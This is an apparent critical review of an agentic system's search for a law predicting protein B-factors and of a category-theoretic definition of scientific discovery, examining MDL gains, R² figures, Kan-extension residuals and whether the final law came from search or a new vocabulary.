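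In iteration 3 the Builder proposed 144 changes, and 16 passed. It tried four features and removed three. The total description length fell from 2,354.1 to 2,016.5 bits, a drop of 337.6. However, the search started from a formula much worse than the one the system already had. When refitted to the same data, the formula from iteration 2 needed 2,070.8 bits, so iteration 3 improved on it by only the 54.3 bits shown in the table.

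### Does the falling R² matter?

The formula explained 68 percent of the variation (R²) after iteration 1 and only 41 percent at the end. Wang and Buehler argue that this isn't a failure, because each R² comes from a different set of proteins and the later sets are harder. Insisting that R² always rise would encourage the agents to keep adding terms to fit unusual proteins. They think the relevant test is whether the new formula beats the old one on the same data.

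The figures they report make it possible to check this. Adding the MDL gain to the change in formula length gives the number of bits saved on the errors alone. If the system encodes errors as a bell curve, as is usual, then for $n$ residues:

$$\text{bits saved on errors} = \frac{n}{2}\log_2 \frac{1-R^2_{\text{old}}}{1-R^2_{\text{new}}}$$

The assumption fits the published numbers well. A bell-curve code would need about 1,950 bits for the final errors, which with 59 bits for the formula makes about 2,010, close to the reported 2,016.5. Solving the equation for the old formula gives these estimates:

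| Iteration | Bits saved on errors | R² of the old formula, refitted (estimate) | R² of the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Wang and Buehler are right that the new proteins caused the fall, since the old formula would have dropped from 0.54 to about 0.38 on the final data. The new formula recovered only about 3 percentage points of variation.

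The new formula was also 10.3 bits shorter than the old one. At this sample size, a change of 0.01 in R² corresponds to about 14 bits, so the new formula would have passed the gate even with a slightly worse fit.

The 44 bits saved on errors warrant caution because the code treats the 1,171 residues as independent observations, even though neighbors in a chain tend to have similar B-factors. The data also come from few proteins. Five or six chains the size of adenylate kinase would supply that many residues.

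The lack of a held-out test is a larger gap. Wang and Buehler call the last group of proteins a "mixed validation slice", but the system fitted the final formula to data that included it. They acknowledge that the R² values don't come from a fixed held-out benchmark.

The formula probably fits the 480 residues from the new proteins poorly. If its R² on the first 691 residues is 0.54, the same as the previous formula's, then its R² on the new ones must be only about 0.22 for the overall figure to be 0.41. It could fit the new proteins better than that only if it fit the earlier ones worse.

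### The accepted law

The final formula uses two quantities for each residue. One is softness, $\phi$, which is the logarithm of compliance, rescaled within the chain in the same way as the B-factors. The logarithm reduces the influence of a few extremely soft residues. The other is participation, $z$, which is how far the residue moves in the slowest mode, ignoring direction and again rescaled within the chain. The law is:

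$$\hat{B}^{(z)} = \alpha + \beta\,\phi\,[z + \theta]_+$$

The fitted constants are $\alpha = -0.1332$, $\beta = 0.2239$ and $\theta = 2.2678$. The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero.

Wang and Buehler call the product "mode-conditioned compliance". In their reading, a residue has a high B-factor only when it is both locally soft and heavily involved in the protein's main collective motion. Softness counts for less when it doesn't line up with that motion.

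Take a residue that is one standard deviation above its chain's average in both softness and participation. The bracket is 1 + 2.2678 = 3.2678, and the prediction is 0.2239 × 3.2678 − 0.1332 = 0.60. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Softness | Participation | Predicted B-factor (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.60 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.15 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.86 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.42 |

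In the top two rows, participation raises the prediction for a soft residue from 0.15 to 0.60, which is consistent with the verbal reading. The reading omits the effect in the bottom two rows, where participation lowers the prediction for a stiff residue from −0.42 to −0.86. A tightly packed residue in the middle of a swinging lobe is therefore predicted to be more rigid than an equally stiff one near the hinge, even though the residue in the lobe travels further in the slowest mode.

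This follows from the form of the law. The bracket is zero only for residues whose participation is more than 2.27 standard deviations below average, and Wang and Buehler note that this is near the lowest value in the data. For nearly all residues the brackets can simply be removed, which gives:

$$\hat{B}^{(z)} \approx -0.13 + 0.51\,\phi + 0.22\,\phi z$$

The main term is softness. The other is an interaction, which makes the effect of softness stronger or weaker depending on participation, which is how much a residue moves in the slowest mode. There is no term for participation alone, so participation doesn't change the prediction for a residue of average softness. It increases the predicted difference between soft and stiff residues.

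A physical argument might support the prediction for stiff residues. Compliance already includes the slowest mode, so a residue that moves a lot in that mode and still has low total compliance must be very stiff in all the other modes. The law might reflect that extra stiffness. Wang and Buehler don't make this argument, and testing it would require separating the slowest mode from the rest of compliance.

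The constant $\alpha$ also shows roughly how correlated softness and participation are. Softness and the B-factors both average zero within each chain. A least-squares fit makes the average prediction equal the average observation, so $\alpha + \beta \times \text{average}(\phi z)$ must be zero. The average of $\phi z$ is therefore 0.1332/0.2239, or about 0.59. Because softness and participation are both rescaled, this average is their correlation. Soft residues usually have high participation, so the two middle rows of the table, where softness and participation have opposite signs, describe less common cases.

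### How much does the interaction add?

The gain of 54.3 bits isn't enough to answer this, because iteration 3 introduced the logarithm of compliance at the same time as the product and also removed the additive terms from the previous formula. Any of these changes could have produced part of the gain. The logarithm alone might matter a lot, because Wang and Buehler say that raw compliance has a few very large values and that the compressed scale describes B-factors better.

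The natural baseline is a formula that uses only softness, fitted to the same 1,171 residues. A second comparison would add participation as a separate term instead of multiplying by it. Wang and Buehler report neither result. Buehler has published the run's code and logs in a repository called BreakingTheWorld, so other researchers can run both comparisons.

In the meantime, the published constants allow a rough estimate. Without the brackets, the law is an ordinary regression on $\phi$ and $\phi z$. If all three constants are least-squares values, dropping the interaction and refitting lowers R² by:

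$$\beta^2\,(v - s^2)$$

Here $v$ is the variance of $\phi z$ and $s$ is the average of $\phi^2 z$. Neither is published, but the reported R² links them:

$$\beta^2\,(\theta^2 + 2\theta s + v) = 0.41$$

If softness and participation both followed bell curves, $v$ would be about 1.35, and more extreme values would make it larger. For $v$ between 1.35 and 2, the interaction adds 0.06 to 0.10 to R². Softness alone would then have an R² of 0.31 to 0.35, or a correlation of 0.56 to 0.59 with the measured B-factors. The additive formula from iteration 2, with an R² of about 0.38, had already accounted for part of that gain over softness alone.

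### Comparison with published results

That estimate for softness alone almost exactly matches what other researchers have found for the ordinary GNM. In *Fast and Anisotropic Flexibility-Rigidity Index for Protein Flexibility and Fluctuation Analysis* (2014), Opron, Xia and Wei tested the GNM on 365 proteins and found an average correlation of 0.565. On sets of small, medium and large proteins, the averages were 0.541, 0.550 and 0.529.

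Other tests give slightly higher values. *Coevolving residues inform protein dynamics profiles and disease susceptibility of nSNVs* reports an average of 0.58 for 39 high-resolution structures. *Generalized spring tensor models for protein fluctuation dynamics and conformation changes* reports an average of 0.59 for 111 proteins, and 0.62 for the 12 with the best resolution. *A Coarse-Grained Elastic Network Atom Contact Model* reports a median of 0.59 for 113 structures.

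The final law's R² of 0.41 corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, which is higher than these averages. The figures are roughly comparable because, for a single quantity rescaled within each chain, the correlation over all residues equals the average of the separate chain correlations, weighted by chain length.

The data still differ in ways that could favor either side. The Breaker picked proteins that would be difficult, which puts the law at a disadvantage, but the agents tried hundreds of changes and scored them on the same residues they used for fitting. The published tests mostly cover many more proteins and use raw compliance rather than its logarithm. Opron and colleagues and Rader and colleagues both give 7 ångströms as the usual cutoff, and a longer cutoff alone could raise or lower the correlation.

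Other improvements to the GNM are about the same size. *Multiscale Gaussian network model (mGNM) and multiscale anisotropic network model (mANM)* (2015) reports B-factor predictions more than 11 percent better than the original model's, which would raise a correlation of 0.565 to about 0.63. *Gaussian network model can be enhanced by combining solvent accessibility in proteins* had already combined the GNM with a second structural property, how exposed each residue is to the surrounding water.

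The most awkward comparison for the law is with a method that uses no modes at all. Opron and colleagues calculate a flexibility index for each residue $i$ from its distances $r_{ij}$ to the other residues:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \dfrac{1}{1 + (r_{ij}/\eta)^{3}}}, \qquad \eta = 3\ \text{ångströms}$$

Close neighbors contribute much more to the sum than distant ones, so the index is essentially a smoother count of how crowded a residue is. With these fixed settings, its correlation averaged 0.626 across the 365 proteins. When the researchers chose the best settings for each protein, the average rose to 0.673.

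Wang and Buehler conclude from their run that protein flexibility depends on participation in the main collective motion as well as on local compliance. The crowding index results don't refute this, since they came from different proteins and both effects could be real. But the index improves on the GNM by almost as much as the law appears to, just by describing local packing better. The interaction would support their conclusion only if it improved predictions from a formula that already included a good local measure, such as the crowding index.

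### What else is in a B-factor

The formula predicts B-factors, which are an imperfect measure of flexibility. Wang and Buehler acknowledge that B-factors also reflect static disorder, how crystallographers refine the structure, and how the molecules pack in the crystal. They describe their law as a compact proxy for the experimental pattern rather than a complete account of how proteins move.

Crystal packing has a large effect. Rader and colleagues cite a comparison by Phillips and coworkers in which the GNM had an average correlation of about 0.65 when it included contacts with neighboring molecules in the crystal. This is about the same as the final law's 0.64, and the GNM gives the slowest mode no special role.

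Song and Jernigan (2007), in *vGNM*, point out that the same protein can have significantly different B-factors in different crystals, which the ordinary GNM cannot explain. The Breaker used an open and a closed structure of adenylate kinase to test how the formula handles a hinge, but some of the difference between their B-factors may come from the crystals rather than the enzyme's motion.

A whole molecule can also rock slightly in the crystal. According to *The effects of rigid motions on elastic network model force constants*, such rigid-body motion can account for almost all of the pattern in X-ray B-factors. Rocking moves the outer parts of a molecule most, and these parts often move a lot in the slowest mode too. Participation might therefore improve the fit partly because it indicates how far a residue is from the center of the protein. Refitting with that distance in place of participation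 would show whether the slowest mode contributes anything more.

Calmodulin, a protein that detects calcium in cells, would be a good further test. *Persistent Sheaf Laplacian Analysis of Protein Flexibility* reports that the GNM makes large errors at calmodulin's residues 65 to 85, which form a flexible hinge. Near a hinge the slowest mode has little amplitude, so the law reduces the effect of softness and moves the prediction toward −0.13, close to the chain average. That would reduce the error if the GNM exaggerates how much the hinge differs from the rest of the protein, and increase it if the GNM understates the difference.

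## The paper of 31 May 2026: discovery defined as a change of vocabulary

The protein run ended with a shorter formula that passed its gate, but ordinary search can also produce such a formula. To tell discovery from search, Wang and Buehler need a definition that works for research records on any subject. They build it from the rules a system works under, the records it holds, and the maps that carry old records into a new set of rules.

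### Regimes and records

Wang and Buehler call a system's rules a regime and give it four parts:

$$b = (\mathcal{S}_b,\ \Gamma_b,\ \mathcal{V}_b,\ L_b)$$

The schema $\mathcal{S}_b$ contains the types of artifact and the operations allowed between them. The grammar $\Gamma_b$ contains the rules for building models, such as whether a formula may multiply two features. $\mathcal{V}_b$ is the gate, and $L_b$ measures description length, though some regimes omit it. Two systems can share a schema and still work in different regimes, for instance if one has a stricter gate.

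The earlier example schema, in which "build" leads from Structure to ContactGraph, is enough to illustrate the definitions. In this example, the system holds three structures (the open and closed forms of adenylate kinase, and calmodulin) and one contact graph for each.

The artifact state at time $t$ is a copresheaf $I_t$, a functor from the schema to sets. Here $I_t$ assigns three artifacts to each type and maps every structure to its graph.

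Provenance comes from a standard construction, the category of elements, written $\int I_t$. Its objects are the individual artifacts, each paired with its type. An arrow runs from $(A, x)$ to $(B, y)$ for every operation $f$ from $A$ to $B$ that turns $x$ into $y$:

$$I_t(f)(x) = y$$

The example has six objects and three non-identity arrows, one from each structure to its graph. If the schema also had an operation that fits a model to a contact graph, each chain would gain a third object, the model, and anyone could follow the arrows back from a model to its structure. Fixing the schema and removing the grammar, gate and scores would leave a conventional knowledge graph, which stores entities and the relations between them.

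The category of elements can't record that a model came from two inputs together, because each arrow starts at a single artifact. ScienceClaw's artifacts often have several parents, so Wang and Buehler also give a version of the theory for operations with several inputs.

### Updates inside a fixed regime

Within one regime, the system reads its records, picks operations that fit them, proposes new artifacts and applies the gate. Wang and Buehler write this cycle as a map $\Phi_b$ from states to states, so that $I_{t+1} = \Phi_b(I_t)$, and search consists of applying the map repeatedly.

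Wang and Buehler would like $\Phi_b$ to be an endofunctor, a functor from a category to itself. It must then act on refinements as well as states. A refinement is a natural transformation that adds to a record without merging old artifacts or altering their history. Whenever $J$ refines $I$, the updated $J$ must refine the updated $I$ in a corresponding way, and $\Phi_b$ must preserve identities and composition of refinements.

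Suppose $J$ is the example state $I$ plus a fourth structure. An update that builds any missing contact graphs meets the requirement, since the updated $J$ contains everything in the updated $I$ and one more graph. An update that fits a single formula to all the proteins on file may not meet it. This update produces a formula fitted to three proteins from $I$ and a formula fitted to four from $J$. The first formula has no copy in the updated $J$ unless the gate treats the two as equivalent. Wang and Buehler let a gate declare such equivalences, which could cover a small change in a coefficient but would be hard to justify for a formula of a different form.

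Wang and Buehler write that software needs stable identifiers, declared input and output types for each tool, recorded parents, a log of failed calls, and no silent merging or deletion before it can be called an endofunctor. These rules help keep one history intact. But the endofunctor condition also compares alternative histories, such as the one with three proteins and the one with four, and logging each carefully doesn't make them agree. Language-model agents also add randomness, so for them Wang and Buehler suggest reading $\Phi_b$ as a relation or as a probability distribution over possible next states.

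None of the paper's proofs uses the condition, so the rest of the theory does not depend on it. The proofs use the refinement itself. Because a refinement agrees with the operations, an operation that turned $x$ into $y$ in the old record also connects their copies in the new one. The new provenance graph therefore contains the old one with all its arrows, and a reader can still trace an old result after the update.

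### The move to a new regime

A regime transition has two maps. The schema map $u: \mathcal{S}_b \to \mathcal{S}_{b'}$ is a functor that sends each old type and operation to its counterpart in the new schema. The preservation map sends each old artifact to its copy in the new state $I'_{t+1}$:

$$\rho: I_t \to u^* I'_{t+1}$$

The symbol $u^*$ means looking at the new state through the old schema, so that only the old types and operations are visible. Wang and Buehler set four conditions:

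1. The schema map keeps distinct types distinct, and likewise distinct operations between the same types, except where the system records that it split, merged or recoded them.
2. The preservation map keeps distinct artifacts distinct and preserves their provenance.
3. If the old gate accepted the old state, the new gate accepts the part of the new state that comes from it.
4. The new gate accepts the new state as a whole.

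If the regimes measure description length, the transported records must also take no more bits than before, or the system must record the increase as due to recoding.

Taken literally, the third condition would stop a system from ever abandoning a theory. Wang and Buehler avoid this by separating evidence from models. A system may withdraw a model if it marks the model as superseded and keeps the evidence. In the protein run, the system dropped its additive formula this way and kept all the protein data.

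Two transitions in a row also make a transition, so an investigation with several changes of vocabulary can count as one large move. The proof needs the extra assumption that a gate which accepts a transported state also accepts any part of it that a preservation map picks out. A description-length gate can violate this assumption, as in the toy example where including a model shortened the total description for a hundred residues but not for ten.

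### Carrying old records into the new schema

The new state mixes old evidence with whatever the system has added. To separate them, Wang and Buehler first transfer the old records into the new schema by left Kan extension, the construction that produced the two rows for Alice Jones in Spivak's database example. They then look for anything in the new state that the transferred records don't account for.

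For a type $A'$ in the new schema, the construction gives:

$$(\mathrm{Lan}_u I_t)(A') \;\cong\; \mathrm{colim}_{\,(uA \to A')}\ I_t(A)$$

The right-hand side is a colimit. For each arrow from an old type to $A'$, including composites, it takes a copy of all the artifacts of that old type. It then glues together any copies that the old operations connect.

Gluing can change what transport predicts. In *Learning Transfers*, Melodia (2026) uses left Kan extensions to study which structure in a trained AI model should survive when people reuse the model for a new task. In one example, Melodia divides points sampled from a circle between two overlapping arcs. If the old category lists the arcs as unrelated parts, transport predicts two separate pieces. If the category also records the overlap, transport glues the arcs along it and predicts one piece, which matches the sample.

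An extended version of the small protein schema keeps Structure, ContactGraph and "build". It adds a type called Stiffness, with an arrow "compute" from ContactGraph to Stiffness, and a type called LabMeasurement, with no arrows to or from any other type.

Two arrows lead from old types to Stiffness: "compute", which starts at ContactGraph, and "build" followed by "compute", which starts at Structure. Collecting artifacts along both gives six items, the three graphs and the three structures. Since "build" connects each structure to its graph, gluing the connected items together leaves three items.

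These three are formal entries, such as "the stiffness of calmodulin's contact graph", with no numerical values yet. They serve the same purpose as the placeholders in Alice Jones's rows. *Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013) gives two names for such entries, Skolem variables in logic and labeled nulls in database theory.

The old types keep their contents. Only the identity arrow leads to Structure, so it keeps its three structures. ContactGraph receives its own three graphs and three more items along "build", but gluing again leaves three. No arrow leads from an old type to LabMeasurement, so its set is empty.

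Suppose the system then computes the three stiffness values, a laboratory supplies four measurements, and the gate accepts everything. A comparison map matches the transported entries with real artifacts:

$$\bar\rho: \mathrm{Lan}_u I_t \to I'_{t+1}$$

The preservation map determines this map completely. The formal entry for calmodulin's stiffness, for example, has to go to whatever "compute" returns for the preserved copy of calmodulin's graph. The residual at each type is the set of artifacts that the comparison map does not reach:

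$$R(A') = I'_{t+1}(A') \setminus \mathrm{im}(\bar\rho_{A'})$$

| Type | Transported entries | Artifacts in the new state | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ContactGraph | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stiffness | 3, without values | 3 | 0 |
| LabMeasurement | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All four measurements are residual. The stiffness values were previously unknown, but they are not residual because the new operation determines them from existing evidence. With an extra arrow from Structure to LabMeasurement, three of the measurements could have counted as transported too, so the result depends on which arrows the schema includes.

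New operations between old types also create formal entries. If the new schema had a second "build" operation with a shorter cutoff distance, ContactGraph would receive six transported entries: the three original graphs and three formal ones for the new cutoff. The original graphs would be unchanged, but transport alone would no longer reproduce the old set exactly, so Wang and Buehler require an explicit preservation map instead of relying on the Kan extension to preserve the old entries.

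The residual counts additions but does not count mergers. If the system stores stiffness as a plain number and two of the proteins have exactly the same stiffness, two formal entries map to a single value, but the residual is still zero. Yet finding that two things are the same can be a major scientific result, as when Maxwell identified light with electromagnetic waves. Melodia counts both, and it would be sensible to extend the residual to do the same.

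### What a fixed schema cannot produce

The paper's first formal result is that a system working in a fixed regime never produces an artifact of a new type. The proof has three steps:

1. A state in regime $b$ is a functor on $\mathcal{S}_b$, so every artifact in it has a type from $\mathcal{S}_b$.
2. The update $\Phi_b$ returns another state in the same regime, so the new artifacts also have types from $\mathcal{S}_b$.
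3. Repeating the update any number of times therefore never leads outside $\mathcal{S}_b$.

Similarly, a spreadsheet with columns for name and age can gain a million rows without gaining a column for height. Wang and Buehler extend the result to new operations, gates, grammar rules and classes of tool, since a fixed regime holds all of these constant. They acknowledge that these early results only "unpack what is already forced" by fixing the schema.

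The result holds for any system, however capable, so it isn't evidence about what current AI can do. It also concerns types rather than ideas. If a schema has a type for written reports, an agent can describe a new physical quantity in a report without creating a new type. A program that can edit its own list of types isn't working in a fixed regime.

Wang and Buehler regard the next result, the Kan obstruction, as the first with real categorical content. It concerns a new type $A'$ that no arrow reaches from any old type:

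1. With no arrows to collect along, the colimit at $A'$ is empty, so $(\mathrm{Lan}_u I_t)(A') = \varnothing$.
2. The comparison map at $A'$ starts from an empty set, so it reaches nothing.
3. If the new state has any accepted artifact of type $A'$, that artifact must be residual.

The four laboratory measurements illustrate this. No reinterpretation of the system's structures and graphs can fill LabMeasurement, because the schema has no route from them to it. The obstruction doesn't apply to Stiffness, which does have a route from the old types. It also follows almost directly from the definitions, since the main step is that collecting from no sources gives an empty set.

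The same proposition shows that the transported artifacts form a state of their own, because applying an operation to a transported artifact always gives another transported artifact. The residual doesn't have this property. For example, a fourth structure might differ slightly from calmodulin's but have exactly the same contacts. If the system treats identical contact graphs as one artifact, the new structure is residual but its contact graph is not. Wang and Buehler therefore describe the residual as a diagnostic that has to be read separately for each type of artifact.

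### The cost of a discovery in bits

If the new regime measures description length, Wang and Buehler define the discovery cost as the number of bits needed to describe the new state to somebody who already has the transported part:

$$L_{b'}\bigl(I'_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{im}(\bar\rho)\bigr)$$

When code lengths are additive, this equals the length of the whole new state minus the length of the transported part. In the example, if each laboratory measurement is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, it takes 10 bits, so the four take 40 bits. The stiffness values add no bits because they are already in the transported part.

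This measures the volume of new records, although the paper presents it as a measure of "how much discovery has occurred". A thousand noisy readings of the same kind would take 10,000 bits, while the entire final protein formula took 59. A large bit count may mean only that the system has collected a lot of data, so the count can't be used to rank discoveries by importance.

The discovery cost also differs from the gains in the protein experiment, because gains such as the 54.3 bits in the final iteration are bits saved, while a discovery cost is the number of bits used. Wang and Buehler at one point describe the gate as measuring "this kind of cost", but they state in their methods section that the gains are not the discovery cost. They don't report a discovery cost in bits for either system, and they list estimating it at scale as an open problem.

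*Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the residual measures how many extra bits a revision needs but doesn't show that the old regime was incapable of the result. In the small schema, a fourth protein structure would need extra bits even though the old regime could have stored it.

### Operations with several inputs

Many scientific operations need more than one input. A researcher might compare the contact graphs of the open and closed forms of adenylate kinase to see which contacts break when the enzyme opens. An ordinary category has no arrow with two starting points, so Wang and Buehler also state their results for multicategories, which allow an operation to have a list of inputs:

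$$(\text{ContactGraph},\ \text{ContactGraph}) \to \text{Comparison}$$

Three stored graphs form nine ordered pairs, counting each graph paired with itself, so transport gives nine formal comparisons. If the system carries out all nine, none is residual.

In an ordinary category, the designer would have to leave this operation out. There would then be no path from the old types to the comparison type, so the Kan obstruction would make all nine comparisons residual. When the schema describes the operation properly, the number of residual comparisons falls from nine to zero, although the system has done the same work on the same evidence.

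Wang and Buehler deal with this by counting the new operation as residual content of the schema. If the measure of description length keeps artifacts and operations separate, the discovery cost has one term for each. Here the artifact term is zero, so only the description length of the comparison operation counts.

The obstruction still applies if an operation needs an input that old evidence can't supply. Suppose the only way to obtain a Calibration is to combine a stiffness value with a laboratory measurement. Transport gives three formal stiffness entries and no measurements, so there are $3 \times 0 = 0$ pairs, and any accepted Calibration is residual.

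The proof assumes that records can be carried forward freely along a map of multicategories, as they can be along an ordinary functor. This is a safe assumption. *Coextension of scalars in operad theory* (2019) notes that for colored operads (another name for multicategories of this kind), viewing new data through an old schema generally has a counterpart that carries records forward freely.

### Residual content without a new vocabulary

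Now suppose the schema doesn't change. Transport then leaves the old records as they were. The system downloads a fourth structure, builds its contact graph and stores both. The comparison map reaches the three old structures and their graphs, so the new structure and its graph are residual.

Under Wang and Buehler's distinction, downloading a structure is retrieval. Search also leaves a residual, because a formula the system finds by adjusting a coefficient is a new artifact of an old type, and the comparison map doesn't reach it.

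Their formal definition does not exclude these cases. Under it, a transition is nontrivial if the new regime contains a type, operation, gate, grammar rule or class of tool that the old schema doesn't generate, *or* if the new state contains accepted artifacts outside the transported part. The download meets the second criterion. It also meets all four conditions for a regime transition if the gate accepts the new records.

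The same problem occurs in the final step of the paper's protein run, where Wang and Buehler count 480 residues from newly added proteins as residual, although the system had stored residues of the same kind from the start. So only a change in the regime, not the residual, can separate discovery from search or retrieval. The paper's statement that discovery needs "regime-extending structure" relies only on the half of the clause about regime change.

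The best reply comes from the paper's conclusion. There, discovery is a verified regime transition "together with" residual content, which makes both necessary. In a table that compares their framework with knowledge graphs, Wang and Buehler also connect the two, listing the residual artifacts alongside the new types, operations or tools "needed to express them". The examples come out as follows:

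| Step | New vocabulary? | Residual artifacts? | Nontrivial under the formal definition? | Discovery under the conclusion's version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download a fourth structure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add LabMeasurement and accept four readings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add an unused type and download a structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the structure doesn't need the new type |
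| Add Stiffness and compute three values | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the new operation counts as residual |

The residual must depend on the new vocabulary, because otherwise a system could make any download count as a discovery by adding an empty type at the same time.

The stiffness case fits the definition less well. A new operation is one of the paper's standard examples of a change in vocabulary, yet everything this operation produces counts as transported. The version for several inputs solves this problem by counting the operation itself as residual, and the ordinary version needs the same rule.

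One of the paper's diagrams suggests a neater repair, in which the system completes an ordinary update in the old schema before changing the schema, and the comparison starts from the updated records. The fourth structure then belongs to the old state and is no longer part of the residual.

Going one step further, one could take everything in the new state that the old schema can express, transport that, and compare it with the whole:

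$$\mathrm{Lan}_u\, u^* I'_{t+1} \to I'_{t+1}$$

Every artifact of an old type is now in the transported part, because its identity arrow carries it there. Only new types can have a residual, so the residual is empty if the schema hasn't changed. Wang and Buehler don't define the residual this way, but they could adopt the change without new mathematics.

### Trivial vocabularies and changing gates

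Even with that repair, a worthless change of vocabulary can leave a residual. Suppose a system adds a type for hinged proteins, with an arrow back to Structure, and files adenylate kinase under it. Because the arrow leads away from the new type, transport supplies nothing there, so the entries are residual. A type for proteins whose names begin with A would give the same result. The residual doesn't distinguish useful types from useless ones, so the gate has to make that distinction.

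The definition does little to stop a transition from weakening the gate. Conditions 3 and 4 both use the *new* regime's gate, which the transition is allowed to change, so a new gate that accepts everything would meet both. The protein run avoided this problem by applying the same description-length rule throughout, but the general definition doesn't require that. Requiring the old gate, or a judge outside the system, to approve the change as well would prevent this. But it could also block important changes, since some in science have been changes in what counts as good evidence.

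An unchanged gate can also mislead if it scores a system only on the evidence used to fit it. Chen and colleagues show this with RNA, which folds by pairing up its bases. Their system designed sequences for 60 target shapes in which some of the pairs cross. A folding program it consulted during design approved its solutions for 43 targets, but only 1 passed when the researchers required three programs to agree. They argue that a gate based on fit and description length would have accepted all 43, because a short procedure had produced designs that fitted the first program exactly.

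They also offer a firmer way of showing that a result was out of reach. An older folding program can only output structures without crossing pairs, so it could never have certified a solution to any of the 60 targets, which all contain crossing pairs. The logic resembles that of Wang and Buehler's first result, since in both cases the answer isn't among the permitted outputs, and Chen and colleagues themselves call their exclusion "shallow". But before the system runs, anyone can check whether the pairs in a target cross. The proof covers only what the old program could certify. The separate finding that the earlier system solved none of the targets is experimental.

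*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) separates the residual from the strength of a scientific claim. A system may produce an artifact that its old schema couldn't hold, with perfect provenance, while the evidence supports only a weak conclusion. The paper proposes a second measure, the gap between the evidence a claim requires and the evidence available. The four laboratory measurements would all be residual whether they supported a general law or only described four samples.

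An older debate about creativity raises the question of whether discovery differs from search. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) recounts that Geraint Wiggins defined the creativity that transforms a conceptual space as an exploratory search through a space of such spaces. By the same reasoning, a program that proposes and tests new schemas is searching through schemas. Wang and Buehler can accept this because they define discovery relative to a stated regime. The same move may be discovery relative to the protein schema and search relative to the program that generates schemas, so a claim of discovery means little until someone states the regime.

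It also matters when researchers write down the schemas. Melodia requires the map between the old and new categories to come from the task and not be fitted to the data, and proves that in one setting a division read off from the data makes the comparison empty. Wang and Buehler's definition has no such rule, so it would allow a researcher to write down both schemas after seeing how the run ended.

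## Does the protein experiment meet the definition?

Under Wang and Buehler's definition, the final protein formula is a discovery only if the system changed its vocabulary to reach it. After the run, they checked this by comparing the vocabulary before and after each iteration. They call this a Kan-transport audit, after the left Kan extension that carries old records into a new schema.

### How the audit worked

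The run left a record of the system's accepted formula at the end of each of its four iterations. Wang and Buehler built a small schema from each record. The schema's types were the physical records behind the formula (such as contact graphs), the quantities computed from them, each individual feature in the formula, the fitted parameters and the B-factor. Features that the gate had rejected got no type.

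They then compared each schema with the next one. They kept the types that appeared in both unchanged and sorted each new type into one of three groups according to how the old types led to it.

A new type is generator-reachable if a single operation with one input leads to it from an old type. The logarithm of compliance is an example, because the system already had compliance. A type is composite-reachable if reaching it takes new intermediate types or an operation with several inputs, and isolated if no route leads to it. In the example schema of structures and contact graphs, Stiffness would be generator-reachable, the comparison of two contact graphs composite-reachable, and LabMeasurement isolated.

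| Transition | New generator-reachable types | New composite-reachable types | Dropped | Change in formula length | MDL gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Thresholded compliance; exposure of chain ends | Boundary product | Old linear parameters | +39.1 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 1 to 2 | None | None | Chain-end and boundary features; old parameters | −14.4 bits | 37.3 bits |
| 2 to 3 | Logarithm of compliance; thresholded participation | Mode-conditioned compliance | Parameters of the additive formula | −10.3 bits | 54.3 bits |

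The first transition lengthened the formula and the other two shortened it. Wang and Buehler conclude that discovery can involve dropping and compressing terms as well as adding them.

The transition in the middle row fits their definition poorly. It added no new types, yet it gained four times as many bits as the first transition, which added three. A gain in bits shows that the formula improved, but not that the vocabulary grew.

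Wang and Buehler label the middle transition an "ontology break" and the other two "regime splits", but they give no rule for the labels. They say in their conclusion that a regime transition can consist of restructuring or compression, but their formal definition lists only additions. Under that definition, the middle transition qualifies only because the system took in 428 more residues, a kind of data it already stored.

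### What is new about the final law

The table has no column for isolated types because there were none, so the Kan obstruction, which makes everything of an isolated type count as new, doesn't apply to any step of the run. Singh calls the obstruction the sharpest line in the paper and describes it as a wall that most agent systems will never cross, and the protein system didn't cross it either.

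Wang and Buehler don't claim that it did. They point out that compliance and the slowest mode were both available from the start. In their account, the discovery is the operation that multiplies softness by participation:

$$(\text{softness},\ \text{participation}) \to \text{mode-conditioned compliance}$$

Under Wang and Buehler's rules for operations with several inputs, the products for the 691 earlier residues count as transported. The residual is then the operation itself and the 480 newly added residues. The added residues are only more data, so the claim of discovery depends on the operation.

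Even the need for two inputs depends on the choice of schema. Softness and participation come from the same contact graph, so a single operation could take that graph and return their product for every residue. Mode-conditioned compliance would then be generator-reachable, as the logarithm of compliance is.

The version with two inputs also needs a rule that both inputs must describe the same residue. Without it, the 691 values of each input could form 691 × 691 = 477,481 products, of which only 691 combine values from the same residue. Wang and Buehler allow operations that work only on some inputs, which would exclude the other products.

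### Could the Builder multiply from the start?

If the Builder's code allowed products before the run began, the system was searching a larger fixed space, most of which it hadn't yet visited, and it didn't need a new vocabulary to reach the final law.

The audit's own table supports this, because it lists a "boundary product" at the first transition, two transitions before the product operation that Wang and Buehler call new. They could answer that operations with different inputs are different operations, so multiplying softness by participation was new even though the system had already multiplied two other quantities. That is a consistent way to read a typed schema, but it means that any program that tries products of its variables makes a discovery each time a new pair fits better. People normally call that search.

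The Builder's reported edits support the same conclusion. They change which features the formula contains, or the thresholds and transformed quantities ("factors") within a feature, but none adds an operation to the rules for writing formulas.

The MDL gate gives another reason for doubt. A code can assign a length in bits only to formulas it can express. The gate compares the old and new formulas under one code, so that code must have been able to express products before the gate could accept one. Someone could have extended the code between iterations, but Wang and Buehler report no such change.

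Wang and Buehler write that the last iteration "searches inside the enlarged regime" and turns the model into the compact multiplicative law, which also fits this reading. If this reading is right, the system found the law by search, after any enlargement of the vocabulary.

This evidence is indirect, and the paper doesn't settle the question because Wang and Buehler don't list the operations that the Builder's grammar allowed. A reader could settle it by checking the code and logs in the BreakingTheWorld repository to see whether the grammar included products before iteration 0 and, if it didn't, whether an agent or a person added them.

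### Two schemas, two verdicts

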